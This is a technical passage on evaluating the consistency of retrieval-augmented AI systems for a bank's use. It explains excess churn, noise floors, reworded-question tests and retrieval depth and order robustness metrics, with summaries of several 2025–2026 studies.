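$$c_i=\tfrac{1}{4}\left[k(L_a,H_a)+k(L_a,H_b)+k(L_b,H_a)+k(L_b,H_b)\right]$$

Excess churn is the average difference over all *N* questions:

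$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-c_i)$$

This is the same as subtracting the noise floor from answer churn, because the noise floor is one minus the average *w* and churn is one minus the average *c*. Here are three possible results for a single question, where A is "30 days" and B is "90 days":

| Old answers | New answers | *w* | *c* | *w* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
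| A, A | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B | A, B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the answers within each state match, but no answer from one state matches any from the other, so excess churn has its highest possible value. In the second row, "90 days" appears only after the change, but the two answers given after the change differ from each other, so they give no reason to blame the change.

The tester has to keep the negative value in the third row, even though it looks like a mistake. Suppose the system picks between A and B by coin toss, both before and after the change. One time in eight, it will give the same answer twice before and the other answer twice after, which adds 1 to the total. One time in four, it will give one A and one B in both states, which subtracts 0.5. All other outcomes add zero, so the average is zero. A tester who replaced the negative values with zeros would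 find excess churn in a system that had not changed.

Excess churn is also not the percentage of questions with a new answer. For exact agreement, the expected value for one question is

$$D_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left(p_{i,L}(y)-p_{i,H}(y)\right)^2$$

where *p<sub>i,L</sub>*(*y*) and *p<sub>i,H</sub>*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after. Suppose the system used to answer "30 days" 90% of the time and "90 days" 10% of the time, and the split is now 60% to 40%. Thirty customers in every hundred now get the wrong period who would not have got it before, but excess churn is only 0.09. Squaring makes moderate shifts look small, so the bank should also look at individual questions.

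### Expanding a web index

Ning used the audit to test what happens when a system can search more documents. The documents came from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and were indexed in seven parts called shards. Ning tested the system with no retrieval, then with one, three and all seven shards. The question, prompt, search method and generator (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) stayed the same. With retrieval, the generator received the top eight documents, each shortened to at most 1,200 characters.

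The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. Ning preregistered it, fixing the questions, the analysis and the conditions for a positive result before seeing any results. The main comparison was between one shard and seven. Two separate searches for each question returned identical documents, and Ning then froze those documents, so retrieval added nothing to the noise floor. An LLM judge compared the answers with no indication of which index they came from.

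According to the judge, answers from the two indexes disagreed 21.125% of the time. Two answers from the same index disagreed 10.875% of the time, so the excess churn was 10.25 percentage points. A tester who asked each question only once per index would have attributed the full 21.125% to the new documents, about twice the excess. The error would have been much larger with exact match, because 81.2% of comparisons differed between indexes but 74.8% differed within one index, mostly because of wording.

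Exact-match accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 16.6% to 15.1%. In 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 started to match. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to a different one. These counts include ordinary variation between runs. Exact match rejects some correct answers, so some of those 155 changes may have involved correct answers. A better measure might have shown a larger fall, or a rise.

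Ning also ran a smaller preregistered test on TriviaQA. After seeing the main results, Ning repeated part of the first test with a second generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives excess churn and changes in exact-match accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Test | Planned in advance? | Excess churn, LLM judge | Excess churn, exact match | Change in accuracy |
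|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 400 questions | Yes, main test | 10.25 (7.19 to 13.44) | 6.44 (4.19 to 8.75) | −1.50 |
| TriviaQA, 200 questions | Yes, supporting test | 2.13 (0.13 to 4.50) | 3.00 (0.00 to 6.25) | +1.25 |
| Natural Questions, 100 questions, second generator | No | 8.75 (4.00 to 14.25) | 7.25 (2.50 to 12.50) | +3.00 |

The main result is strong evidence that the larger index changed answers. The TriviaQA effect is in the same direction but much smaller, and its intervals reach or nearly reach zero. The third test reused a random subset of the original 400 questions rather than new ones, and it changed both the model and how Ning accessed it.

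In another analysis added later, Ning counted "stable flips", which are questions where both old answers agree, both new answers agree, and the old and new answers differ. There were 40 on Natural Questions, or 10% of the questions, and they contributed 10.00 of the 10.25 points of excess churn. There were 5 on TriviaQA and 6 with the second generator. Some stable flips happen by chance, as the coin-toss example shows. If all the noise on Natural Questions came from questions whose answers vary like coin tosses, 87 such questions would produce the observed noise floor, and about 11 of them would show a stable flip by chance. So most of the 40 are probably effects of the larger index.

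A stable flip can be an improvement, so someone has to read the flips to decide which of them matter. When the system searched one shard, it twice answered that it did not know who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*. When it searched seven, it twice correctly named Polly Walker. Its answer to a question about Darth Vader's star destroyer changed from the *Devastator*, which matched the reference, to the *Executor*, another of his ships. A question about the top three horses in the Grand National did not give a year, and the answer changed from the 2013 race to the 2019 one.

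The top eight documents from the two indexes had only 1.19 documents in common on average, so it's perhaps surprising that so many answers stayed the same. The generator may have relied on its own knowledge, which the prompt allowed, and it scored higher with no documents (17.6%). Answers about a bank's private rules depend much more on the retrieved text. Replacing seven of eight articles could change more of the bank's answers if the new articles disagree with the old ones.

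All of these tests added shards in the same order, so the changes may have come from particular documents in the later shards rather than from the size of the index. Both generators belong to the DeepSeek family, and all the questions are in English. No human checked the judge's verdicts, although an OpenAI model acting as judge agreed with 95.7% of them on a sample of 50 questions and found slightly more excess churn. Ning suggests using the same audit for a new retriever or a new way of cutting documents into chunks, but did not test either.

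### Ten runs per question in a deployed system

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured run-to-run variation in an agentic system at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. They asked each of 739 questions ten times, keeping the model, documents and settings fixed. Each question came with a page that answers it. A run counted as successful if the system retrieved that page, whether or not its final answer was right.

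The system found the page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, and in every run for 50.9% (about 376 questions). It never found the page for about 226 questions, and found it in only some runs for the other 137. The success rate for those 137 was about 57%, so the result of one run doesn't reliably predict the result of the next. Asking again won't help much with the 226 questions, which need a different remedy.

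Ten answers to one question make 45 pairs, or 33,255 pairs for the whole test. An LLM judge classified 8,092 of them, about 24%, as not matching. If the company changed its system and compared one run before with one run after, it should expect about a quarter of the answers to differ even if the change had no effect. An embedding-based similarity score averaged 0.90 across all pairs, which would have suggested much closer agreement.

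For each pair of differing answers, Gupta and colleagues compared the logs of the two runs to find the first step at which they differed:

| First difference between the two runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type or wording of searches | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| Final text only | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 990 | 12.2% |
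| Choice of tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

The most common difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 1,623 pairs, or 20.1%. For a question about administrator and usage reports, for example, one run started with four searches and another with three. Gupta and colleagues conclude that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency. This is plausible but can't be established from the logs alone. The first difference between two runs may have had no effect on the answer, and when several steps differ, the inconsistency is always attributed to the earliest. The study also doesn't report how often the number of searches differed between runs that gave the same answer. If it differed just as often in those runs, it would be a poor explanation. Fixing the number of searches would show whether it affects consistency, but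 Gupta and colleagues leave this test to future work. The shares also depend on similarity cut-offs that they did not vary.

Even when two runs made practically the same searches, their answers could contradict each other. The LLM judge found contradictions in 185 of the 1,454 pairs that differed only in their final text. In one pair, the first answer said production sandboxes (separate working areas within the product) cannot be reset, and the second said they can, with caution. A contradiction is worse for the customer than a missing detail, which was the more common difference in this group.

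Gupta and colleagues also tested a simpler system that searches once and then answers. It found the right page just as often (61.8%). The judge rated its claims slightly more accurate and much better supported by the documents, but its answers less complete. They don't report results from repeat runs of this system, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from letting the model plan its searches.

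### Choosing the number of repeats

Measuring run-to-run variation requires at least two answers per question in each state. Two can be enough to estimate excess churn over several hundred questions, but they are too few to judge any particular question. If the system answers a question correctly half the time, the margin of error on that rate is about 31 percentage points with 10 runs, 18 with 30, and 14 with 50.

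With a fixed budget, the bank has to choose between more questions and more repeats. For an overall estimate, 1,000 questions asked twice will usually be better than 40 questions asked 50 times, because questions differ so much from one another. Small tests can also be unsteady. In *STALE* (2026), overall accuracy had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points across five runs on 20 items. More repeats make sense when the bank has a short list of important questions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) put each of 15 prompts about bird flu to both models 30 times. The study tested reworded prompts separately to avoid mixing the effect of wording with ordinary variation.

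Rare failures take the most repeated runs to detect. If a system fails on a question 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, and about 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. As the number of runs grows, the share of questions passed in every run falls and the share passed in at least one run rises, so two systems' rates are comparable only if the tests used the same number of runs.

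The bank could ask every question twice, then run 30 or more repeats of each question whose answer flipped. It should leave the first two answers out of the second estimate, because it picked these questions for how unusual those answers looked. This will still miss some damaged questions, as Xu and Wu's comparison of single runs with 50 repeats showed.

The repeats should use the same settings as the live system. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore kept the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers. If the live system is agentic, each repeat has to include the searches, because repeating only the final step would leave out much of the variation. Server load also changes during the day, so if the bank runs all the old-state tests in the morning and all the new-state tests in the afternoon, it may mistake an effect of load for an effect of its change. Ning mixed the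 order of the states and reversed it for the second set of answers.

### Resampling whole questions

A confidence interval has to account for answers to the same question being related. Suppose the bank asks 100 questions ten times each, and the system always gets the same 70 right. If the bank treats the 1,000 answers as independent, it gets a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But the nine extra runs added no information about how the system would do on other questions, so the correct margin is about 9 points.

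The bootstrap is a simple way to avoid this mistake. A computer draws 400 questions at random with replacement from a test of 400, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. Each time it draws a question, it includes all of that question's answers and comparisons. It then calculates excess churn for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

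Ning did this 50,000 times and got the interval of 7.19 to 13.44 points for the main test. Each question has four before-and-after comparisons, and all four disagree in a stable flip, so treating the 1,600 comparisons as independent would have made the interval about half as wide. The same problem arises if several of the bank's questions depend on one article, because a change to that article can affect them all. In that case, it's better to draw whole groups of related questions.

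Ning's interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It would take new tests to estimate how much excess churn would have varied with different shards, another prompt or a later version of the model.

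## Testing with reworded questions

Customers rarely type a question exactly as it appears in the bank's test set. Different wording can make the retriever fetch different documents, and can make the generator answer differently even from the same documents. The bank can separate these effects by running its reworded questions twice, once with a new search for each wording and once with the same documents for every wording of a question.

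### How to run the test

The bank writes about five rewordings of each question in its test set, or has a language model write them. Someone checks that each rewording still asks for the same thing. The bank runs each rewording separately through the whole system. It then runs them through the generator alone, giving it the documents retrieved for the original question each time. For 200 questions with five rewordings each, this produces 2,000 answers and 4,000 pairs to compare.

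*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* defines three measures for this test. Retriever consistency is the average overlap, over all pairs of wordings, between the sets of documents that they retrieve. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets *S* and *T*, this is

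$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

Suppose one wording retrieves articles A, B, C, D and E, and another retrieves A, B, C, F and G. The two sets share three of seven distinct articles, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. This sounds low for two searches that agree on three articles out of five. The measure also ignores the articles' order and usefulness. Two searches that differ in only one of five articles have an overlap of 0.67, but that one article may be the only one with the answer.

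The other two measures are the average agreement *C* between pairs of answers. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is rewording *i*, *q*<sub>0</sub> the original question, *R* the retriever and *G* the generator, then

- end-to-end consistency compares the answers *G*(*p<sub>i</sub>*, *R*(*p<sub>i</sub>*)), where each wording gets its own search
- generator consistency compares the answers *G*(*p<sub>i</sub>*, *R*(*q*<sub>0</sub>)), where every wording gets the original question's documents.

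Suppose four wordings of a question get the answer "30 days" and a fifth gets "90 days". End-to-end consistency is then 0.6. If all five wordings get "30 days" when given the same documents, generator consistency is 1 and the retriever caused the disagreement. If the fifth still gets "90 days", generator consistency is also 0.6, and better search probably won't help.

The difference between the two scores is a reasonable estimate of how much the retriever contributes to the inconsistency, but it depends on which documents the bank holds fixed. If the original question retrieved useless documents, the generator may reply "I can't find this" five times and score as perfectly consistent. The bank could check the estimate with a third run that keeps the original wording and gives the generator each rewording's documents in turn. Both scores also include run-to-run variation, which a bank whose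 system samples its answers should measure by asking each wording twice.

### Results for ordinary RAG systems

The same paper later trains a generator to be more consistent, but it first measures two systems without that training. Their generators were the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. A dense retriever searched Wikipedia and returned five chunks of 512 tokens. A larger Llama model wrote five rewordings of each question. The generators always chose the most probable token, and an LLM judged whether their answers agreed.

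The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require facts from more than one document. Accuracy is measured by exact match for the first four datasets and by an LLM judge for the last two, which have long answers.

| Dataset | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Document overlap | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, reworded |
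|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 88.5 | 32.5 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 71.9 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 | 76.4 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 | 69.7 | 36.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 27.1 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 | 68.2 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 58.8 |

Average accuracy changed by less than three points on every dataset, but between 22% and 52% of pairs of answers disagreed. Every score for the original wording is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 questions per dataset. With so few questions, a change of two or three points in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

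On MuSiQue, both answers must have been wrong in most of the pairs that disagreed. Even under a looser measure, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, the system answered only 11.0% of reworded questions correctly. At most 22% of pairs could therefore include a correct answer, but 52% of pairs disagreed.

Holding the documents fixed removed about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA (from 22.2% of pairs to 11.5%), two-fifths on MuSiQue, and a quarter to a third on the other four datasets. A retriever that returned identical documents for every wording would therefore still have left more than half of the disagreement. With Qwen-2.5-3B, fixed documents removed between 22% and 54% of the disagreement on the five datasets tested.

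The judge may have overstated consistency because its instructions included the two answers but not the question. For short answers, the judge had to decide only whether the two were consistent with each other. "Sweden" and "Stockholm" are consistent in that sense, but they can't both be the right answer to a question that asks for the city where someone was born. The paper also used different judges for the two generators, so its figures are a poor guide to which generator is more consistent.

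Low document overlap is not necessarily a problem. TriviaQA had the second-lowest overlap, equivalent to two or three shared documents out of five, but the highest consistency. Many passages probably contained the answers to its questions, or the model already knew them. Within a single dataset, however, overlap was closely related to consistency. These are the results for Natural Questions, in percent, with the questions grouped by overlap:

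| Document overlap | Share of questions | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 31 | 41.5 | 67.0 | 25.5 |
| 20 to 50 | 45 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 14.4 |
| 50 to 100 | 24 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 4.3 |

Generator consistency is almost the same in all three groups, so the questions with low overlap were not simply harder to answer consistently. The different documents therefore probably caused the extra disagreement. A bank could run the same comparison on its own questions to find which ones need better retrieval.

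### Rewording questions without retrieval

The generator is also sensitive to wording when it has no documents. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematics datasets. The models always generated the most probable next token. Each answer to a factual question was marked correct, incorrect or not attempted.

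Average accuracy across the different wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Faghih and colleagues also calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions whose mark on the original wording differed from their most common mark across all wordings. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the most common mark was used, but its mismatch rate was 13.9%, and 29.7% of questions got at least two different marks.

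Some of these changes don't involve a correct answer. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B got different marks for 47.2% of SimpleQA questions, but it answered only 1.1% correctly with the original wording. Most of its changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one.

Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model was right under at least one wording. This oracle score is the accuracy a system would have if someone always picked the best of its answers. In some cases it was about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They take this as evidence that the models had stored the answers but did not produce them reliably, because a lucky guess is unlikely when a question isn't multiple-choice. This reasoning is convincing when the answer is a city or a person's name, but less so when only a few answers are plausible. The score also rises with the number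 of rewordings.

Larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. The newest of the 13 models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Systems that decide when to search

Some systems, called adaptive RAG, search only when the model seems to need it, so a question's wording can affect whether a search happens. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two such designs. DRAGIN starts a search when the model's internal signals, such as token probabilities, suggest uncertainty. Search-o1 lets the model write its own searches while it reasons. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and the larger QwQ-32B, and most tests used BM25 for retrieval.

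Jang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six datasets and changed them in six ways. They made the wording more casual or harder to read, turned questions into statements or commands, and added spelling or grammatical errors. Twelve volunteers also wrote two rewrites each for 100 questions from every dataset.

The human rewrites changed the decision to search or not in up to 55% of cases. Random token choice was not the main reason, because in a separate check on SQuAD the rate was 44.6% at temperature zero and between 42.7% and 45.5% at three higher temperatures. A changed decision does harm only when the system skips the search and its closed-book answer is wrong. With spelling errors, this happened on up to 9.4% of questions.

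A model has more chances to go wrong when a question needs several searches. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The model's first searches were almost identical for the original question and a human rewrite. By the fourth search, the model working from the rewrite was looking for a Korean director, although the film in question, *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, is Ethiopian. Jang and colleagues argue that this drift causes models to miss documents and then answer incorrectly. Searches that drifted further missed the right documents more often, but the correlation between missing documents and lost accuracy was weak, with a magnitude of 0.20 for Search-o1.

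### Why accuracy falls in some tests but not others

Jang and colleagues found clear drops in accuracy, while the other two studies found little change. The adaptive designs can't be the main explanation, because Jang and colleagues also tested ordinary RAG, which always searches, and its accuracy fell too. These are its scores with Llama-3.1-8B, as the percentage of outputs that contained the reference answer, averaged over three runs:

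| Dataset | Original | Command | Casual | Spelling errors | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 30.1 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Natural Questions | 35.3 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| TriviaQA | 66.3 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.1 | 36.0 | 26.6 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| HotpotQA | 42.1 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The change in accuracy depended mostly on the type of rewording. Turning a question into a command changed accuracy by about three points or less, similar to what *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* found with clean rewordings and the same generator. Spelling errors and human rewrites lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 points on every dataset except MuSiQue, where accuracy was already low. The human rewrites cover fewer questions, so their scores are less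 precise, but accuracy was also lower on most datasets when Jang and colleagues compared accuracy on the same questions.

The spelling errors were severe. In one example, software turned a question about a film director's child into "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". A misspelled word usually adds nothing to a BM25 score. Even with a dense retriever, which should cope better with misspellings, DRAGIN's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 37.6% to 23.0% when the questions contained spelling errors. The human rewrites were much shorter than the other versions, so they probably gave the retriever fewer useful words.

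Results also depend on the measure used. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write rewordings that expose failures, and counts only questions that the system answered correctly in their original wording. It therefore measures how often rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one (the negative-flip rate), which can be high even when average accuracy hasn't changed. Because the model is trained to find failures, its rewordings will also cause more of them than ordinary customers' wording would.

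This means the bank's test can miss much of the damage that real messages cause if it uses only neat, model-written rewordings. The test should also include short and misspelled questions, and report their results separately so that an overall average doesn't hide them.

### Checking that a rewording asks the same question

A changed answer may be correct if the rewording changes the question's meaning. For example, a bank customer might ask "How long until my savings account closes?" or "How long do I have to close my savings account?" These look alike, but the first is about processing time and the second is about a deadline.

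Rewordings that change a question's meaning can produce a false result. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, a language model reworded HotpotQA questions both with and without being given the correct answer. Without the answer, it changed a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. Exact-match accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on rewordings written with the answer, and 27.4% on those written without it. A tester using only the last set would have reported a drop of nearly ten points, mostly caused by faulty rewordings.

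A model that sees the answer while rewording a question could include hints in the new wording, although the paper reports finding no such leaks. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, the model reworded the questions without seeing an answer, so some of the inconsistency there may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

Faghih and colleagues checked reworded questions automatically. They discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, since these test very little. A language model then checked whether the two questions had the same meaning, and a smaller model checked whether each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the dataset.

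The lowest agreement was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so Faghih and colleagues repeated that test using only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. They conclude that stricter checking left their findings unchanged. That holds for the weaker models, such as Llama-3 8B, whose mismatch rate only fell from 13.7% to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. For strong models, imperfect rewordings may therefore have caused a substantial part of the measured inconsistency, so the bank has to check its test questions more carefully if its system is strong.

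Jang and colleagues had two people inspect 100 of the model-written versions; one approved 96% and the other 98%. The human rewrites are harder to judge. The volunteers saw the correct answer and had to keep it valid, but their instructions also allowed them to drop, add or simplify information. For example, the film question originally asked which film had the older director, but the rewrite asks who was born first. A good answer to the rewrite would name a person, and the scoring would mark it wrong unless it also named the film. Embeddings are poor at detecting this kind of change, so the high embedding similarity that Jang and colleagues cite is weak evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

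The model that writes the rewordings should preferably not be one of the models under test. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles and warns that a model may have an advantage on questions written in its own style. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, checked their meaning and was one of the 13 models tested. It had the lowest mismatch rate on both mathematics sets, which may be a coincidence.

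A bank can avoid much of this by collecting real messages from customers who wanted the same thing. Two staff members can then decide, without seeing the system's answers, whether one reply would serve both customers in each pair of messages. If they disagree about a pair, the bank should leave it out of the consistency score, because the wording may be ambiguous enough to justify two answers.

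## Testing with more documents, fewer documents and different orders

An operator can also change an answer by changing the number or order of the retrieved documents. The bank might raise its retrieval depth from 5 to 10, or install a reranker that puts the same articles in a different order. To test for this, the bank keeps the wording of each question fixed, varies the number and order of the documents, and marks every answer. It also records the closed-book answer, which the model gives without any documents, to see whether retrieval helped.

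### Three measures of retrieval robustness

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures for this test. Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be the mark for question *q* with *k* documents in order *o*, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong, and let *f*(*q*, 0) be the mark for the closed-book answer. *Q*, *K* and *O* are the sets of questions, depths and orders in the test. **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

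The no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of answers with documents that are at least as good as the closed-book answer:

$$\text{NDR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K||O|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in K}\sum_{o\in O}\mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\right]$$

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) compares each depth with all the smaller ones. With the depths in increasing order *k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub> and so on, an answer passes if it is at least as good as every answer from fewer documents in the same kind of order:

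$$\text{RSR}=\frac{1}{|Q|(|K|-1)|O|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{i>1}\sum_{o\in O}\mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\text{ for all }j<i\right]$$

Retrieval order robustness (ROR) uses the standard deviation σ of the marks across orders. Marks between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so Cao and colleagues double it before subtracting it from 1:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in K}\left(1-2\,\sigma_{o\in O}[f(q,k,o)]\right)$$

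Suppose the bank tests the question about closing a savings account with 5, 10 and 25 retrieved documents. It tries the retriever's order, the reverse, and a random order. The model happens to answer correctly without any documents, because many banks have the same notice period.

| Order | 5 documents | 10 documents | 25 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | wrong |
| Reversed | right | wrong | right |
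| Random | right | right | right |

Seven of the nine answers are as good as the closed-book answer, so the no-degradation rate is 7/9, or 0.78. For size robustness, the bank checks the six answers at depths 10 and 25. The original order fails at 25 and the reversed order fails at 10, so four of six pass and the score is 0.67. (The reversed order passes at 25 because being right again is at least as good as anything before it.)

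The three answers at depth 5 agree, so the order robustness score at that depth is 1. At depths 10 and 25, two answers are right and one is wrong. The standard deviation of 1, 1 and 0 is 0.471, and the score is 1 minus twice that, or about 0.06, at each of these depths. The average over the three depths is 0.37.

### What a high score can hide

With three orders and answers marked right or wrong, the order score for a question at one depth is 1 if all three marks agree and about 0.06 if they don't. An average of 0.90 therefore means that correctness changed with the order for about 10.6% of question-depth pairs, and an average of 0.75 means that it changed for more than a quarter. This interpretation doesn't apply to tests with other numbers of orders. A question that the system gets right in 119 of 120 orders scores 0.82, because the standard deviation depends on how rare the failure is.

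The no-degradation rate is hard to compare between models. A question can fail only if the closed-book answer was right. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is closed-book accuracy and *f* is the share of right closed-book answers that become wrong with documents, then

$$\text{NDR}=1-A_0 f$$

Suppose two models each lose 10% of their right answers when they receive documents. The first answers 20% of the questions correctly without documents and scores 0.98. The second answers 60% correctly and scores 0.94, although it is no more likely to lose any particular right answer. A model that answers only 15% correctly without documents can't score below 0.85, even if it gets all of those questions wrong with retrieval. To compare models fairly, a tester should also report *f*, the negative-flip rate from closed-book to retrieval.

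The bank has a different problem with this measure because a model won't have learned most of the bank's private rules during training. Nearly all the model's closed-book answers will be wrong, so its no-degradation rate will be close to 1 however the documents affect its answers. The bank would learn more by using the current retrieval depth as its baseline and counting the answers that change from right to wrong at the new depth.

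Size robustness penalizes a wrong answer only if the system answered the same question correctly with fewer documents. A system that answers correctly with 5 documents and wrongly at every larger depth fails every check, but it would pass them all if it were wrong at every depth. Because a system that gets every question wrong scores 1 on all three measures, they are useful only alongside accuracy.

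Long answers make size robustness harder to interpret. If a tester gives a mark for each point an answer covers, losing one minor detail at a larger depth counts as a failure, just as losing the whole answer does. Marks that varied at random across six depths, with no ties, would still give a size robustness of 0.29 on average, because a larger depth would sometimes get the highest mark so far by chance.

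### Results at depths from 5 to 100

Cao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama 3 models, on 1,500 questions. They took 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, whose questions have answers with several parts. Two retrievers, BM25 and a dense one, searched about 20 million chunks of Wikipedia. The models received between 5 and 100 of these chunks, in the three orders from the example above.

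All the models scored above 80% on every measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this robustness surprisingly high, because earlier studies had found much worse results with documents written or chosen to mislead the model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may score differently.

Average accuracy generally rose as the models received more documents. However, the extra documents corrected some answers and made others wrong, which Cao and colleagues call a performance trade-off among individual samples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as GPT-4o and o3-mini but less robust, so Cao and colleagues consider the two OpenAI models the better choice.

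Mistral-Large lost the most from this trade-off among the examples discussed. It beat o3-mini without documents, but with documents it did worse than both o3-mini and its own closed-book score. On about 14% of all samples, it answered correctly without documents but incorrectly with them. The negative-flip rate must be higher, because it counts only the questions the model answered correctly without documents. If Mistral-Large had answered 60% of the questions correctly without documents, for example, it would have lost almost a quarter of those answers.

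Larger Llama models were more accurate than smaller ones but not always more robust. The 8-billion-parameter model had a higher overall robustness score than the 70-billion-parameter one, mainly because its no-degradation rate was higher. Cao and colleagues explain that large models answer more questions correctly from memory, so their answers with retrieval are compared against a higher baseline. The formula above supports this explanation, so the larger model's lower score doesn't necessarily show that documents distract it more easily.

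Recommendations differ on how many documents to use. Cao and colleagues suggest that an operator with enough money can keep adding documents up to the model's input limit. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, advise against going far beyond 10. In their tests, a reranker usually put a relevant passage near the top if the search had found one, so a longer list mostly added irrelevant text. The two recommendations come from different retrieval systems, and Cao and colleagues didn't use a reranker. The bank could plot how often its retriever finds the right article as the number of documents increases, and choose the number where the curve flattens. It should still check for negative flips, because a setting with higher average accuracy can make some correct answers that customers rely on wrong.

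Cao and colleagues used greedy decoding but ran each set-up only once, so some of the lost robustness could be run-to-run variation. Marking errors could also contribute, as their LLM judge agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of a sample of 2,000. An error rate of a few percent matters when the shortfall in robustness is only 10 to 20 points.

### What an oracle score cannot show

Cao and colleagues also calculated oracle scores, which measure how accurate a system would be if someone always picked the best of its answers. For retrieval depth, they took the best answer from the current depth and all smaller ones. Between 10 and 75 documents, this score rose much more than ordinary accuracy did, so the models were getting questions wrong at larger depths that they had answered correctly at smaller ones. Another oracle score used the closed-book answer whenever documents made the answer worse. This would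 have raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points for both Mistral-Large and o3-mini.

These gains depend on knowing which answer is right, and a deployed system doesn't have that information, so they don't show how much accuracy a better system could recover. If the bank's system answers "30 days" with 5 documents and "90 days" with 25, the oracle picks whichever matches the correct answer. The customer can't do this, and neither can the bank for a question outside its test set.

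The oracle score also rises with the number of attempts, even if the changes to the documents have no effect. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of getting a question right on any run. The chance that at least one of three runs is right is 87.5%, so an oracle would gain 37.5 points from three runs on the same input. A fair comparison would give the oracle the same number of answers from repeated runs on unchanged input. Cao and colleagues didn't make this comparison. They conclude from the large gains across document orders that each question has its own best order, but chance could account for some of those gains.

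A real system could take the most common answer across several orders. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) compared this kind of vote with an oracle that always had the best of six orders, using answers from two Gemini models. Average accuracy was 62.9% with a single order, 64.0% with the vote and 67.4% with the oracle. With the worst of the six orders, it was 58.0%. Voting achieved only about a quarter of the oracle's gain and required six answers per question instead of one.

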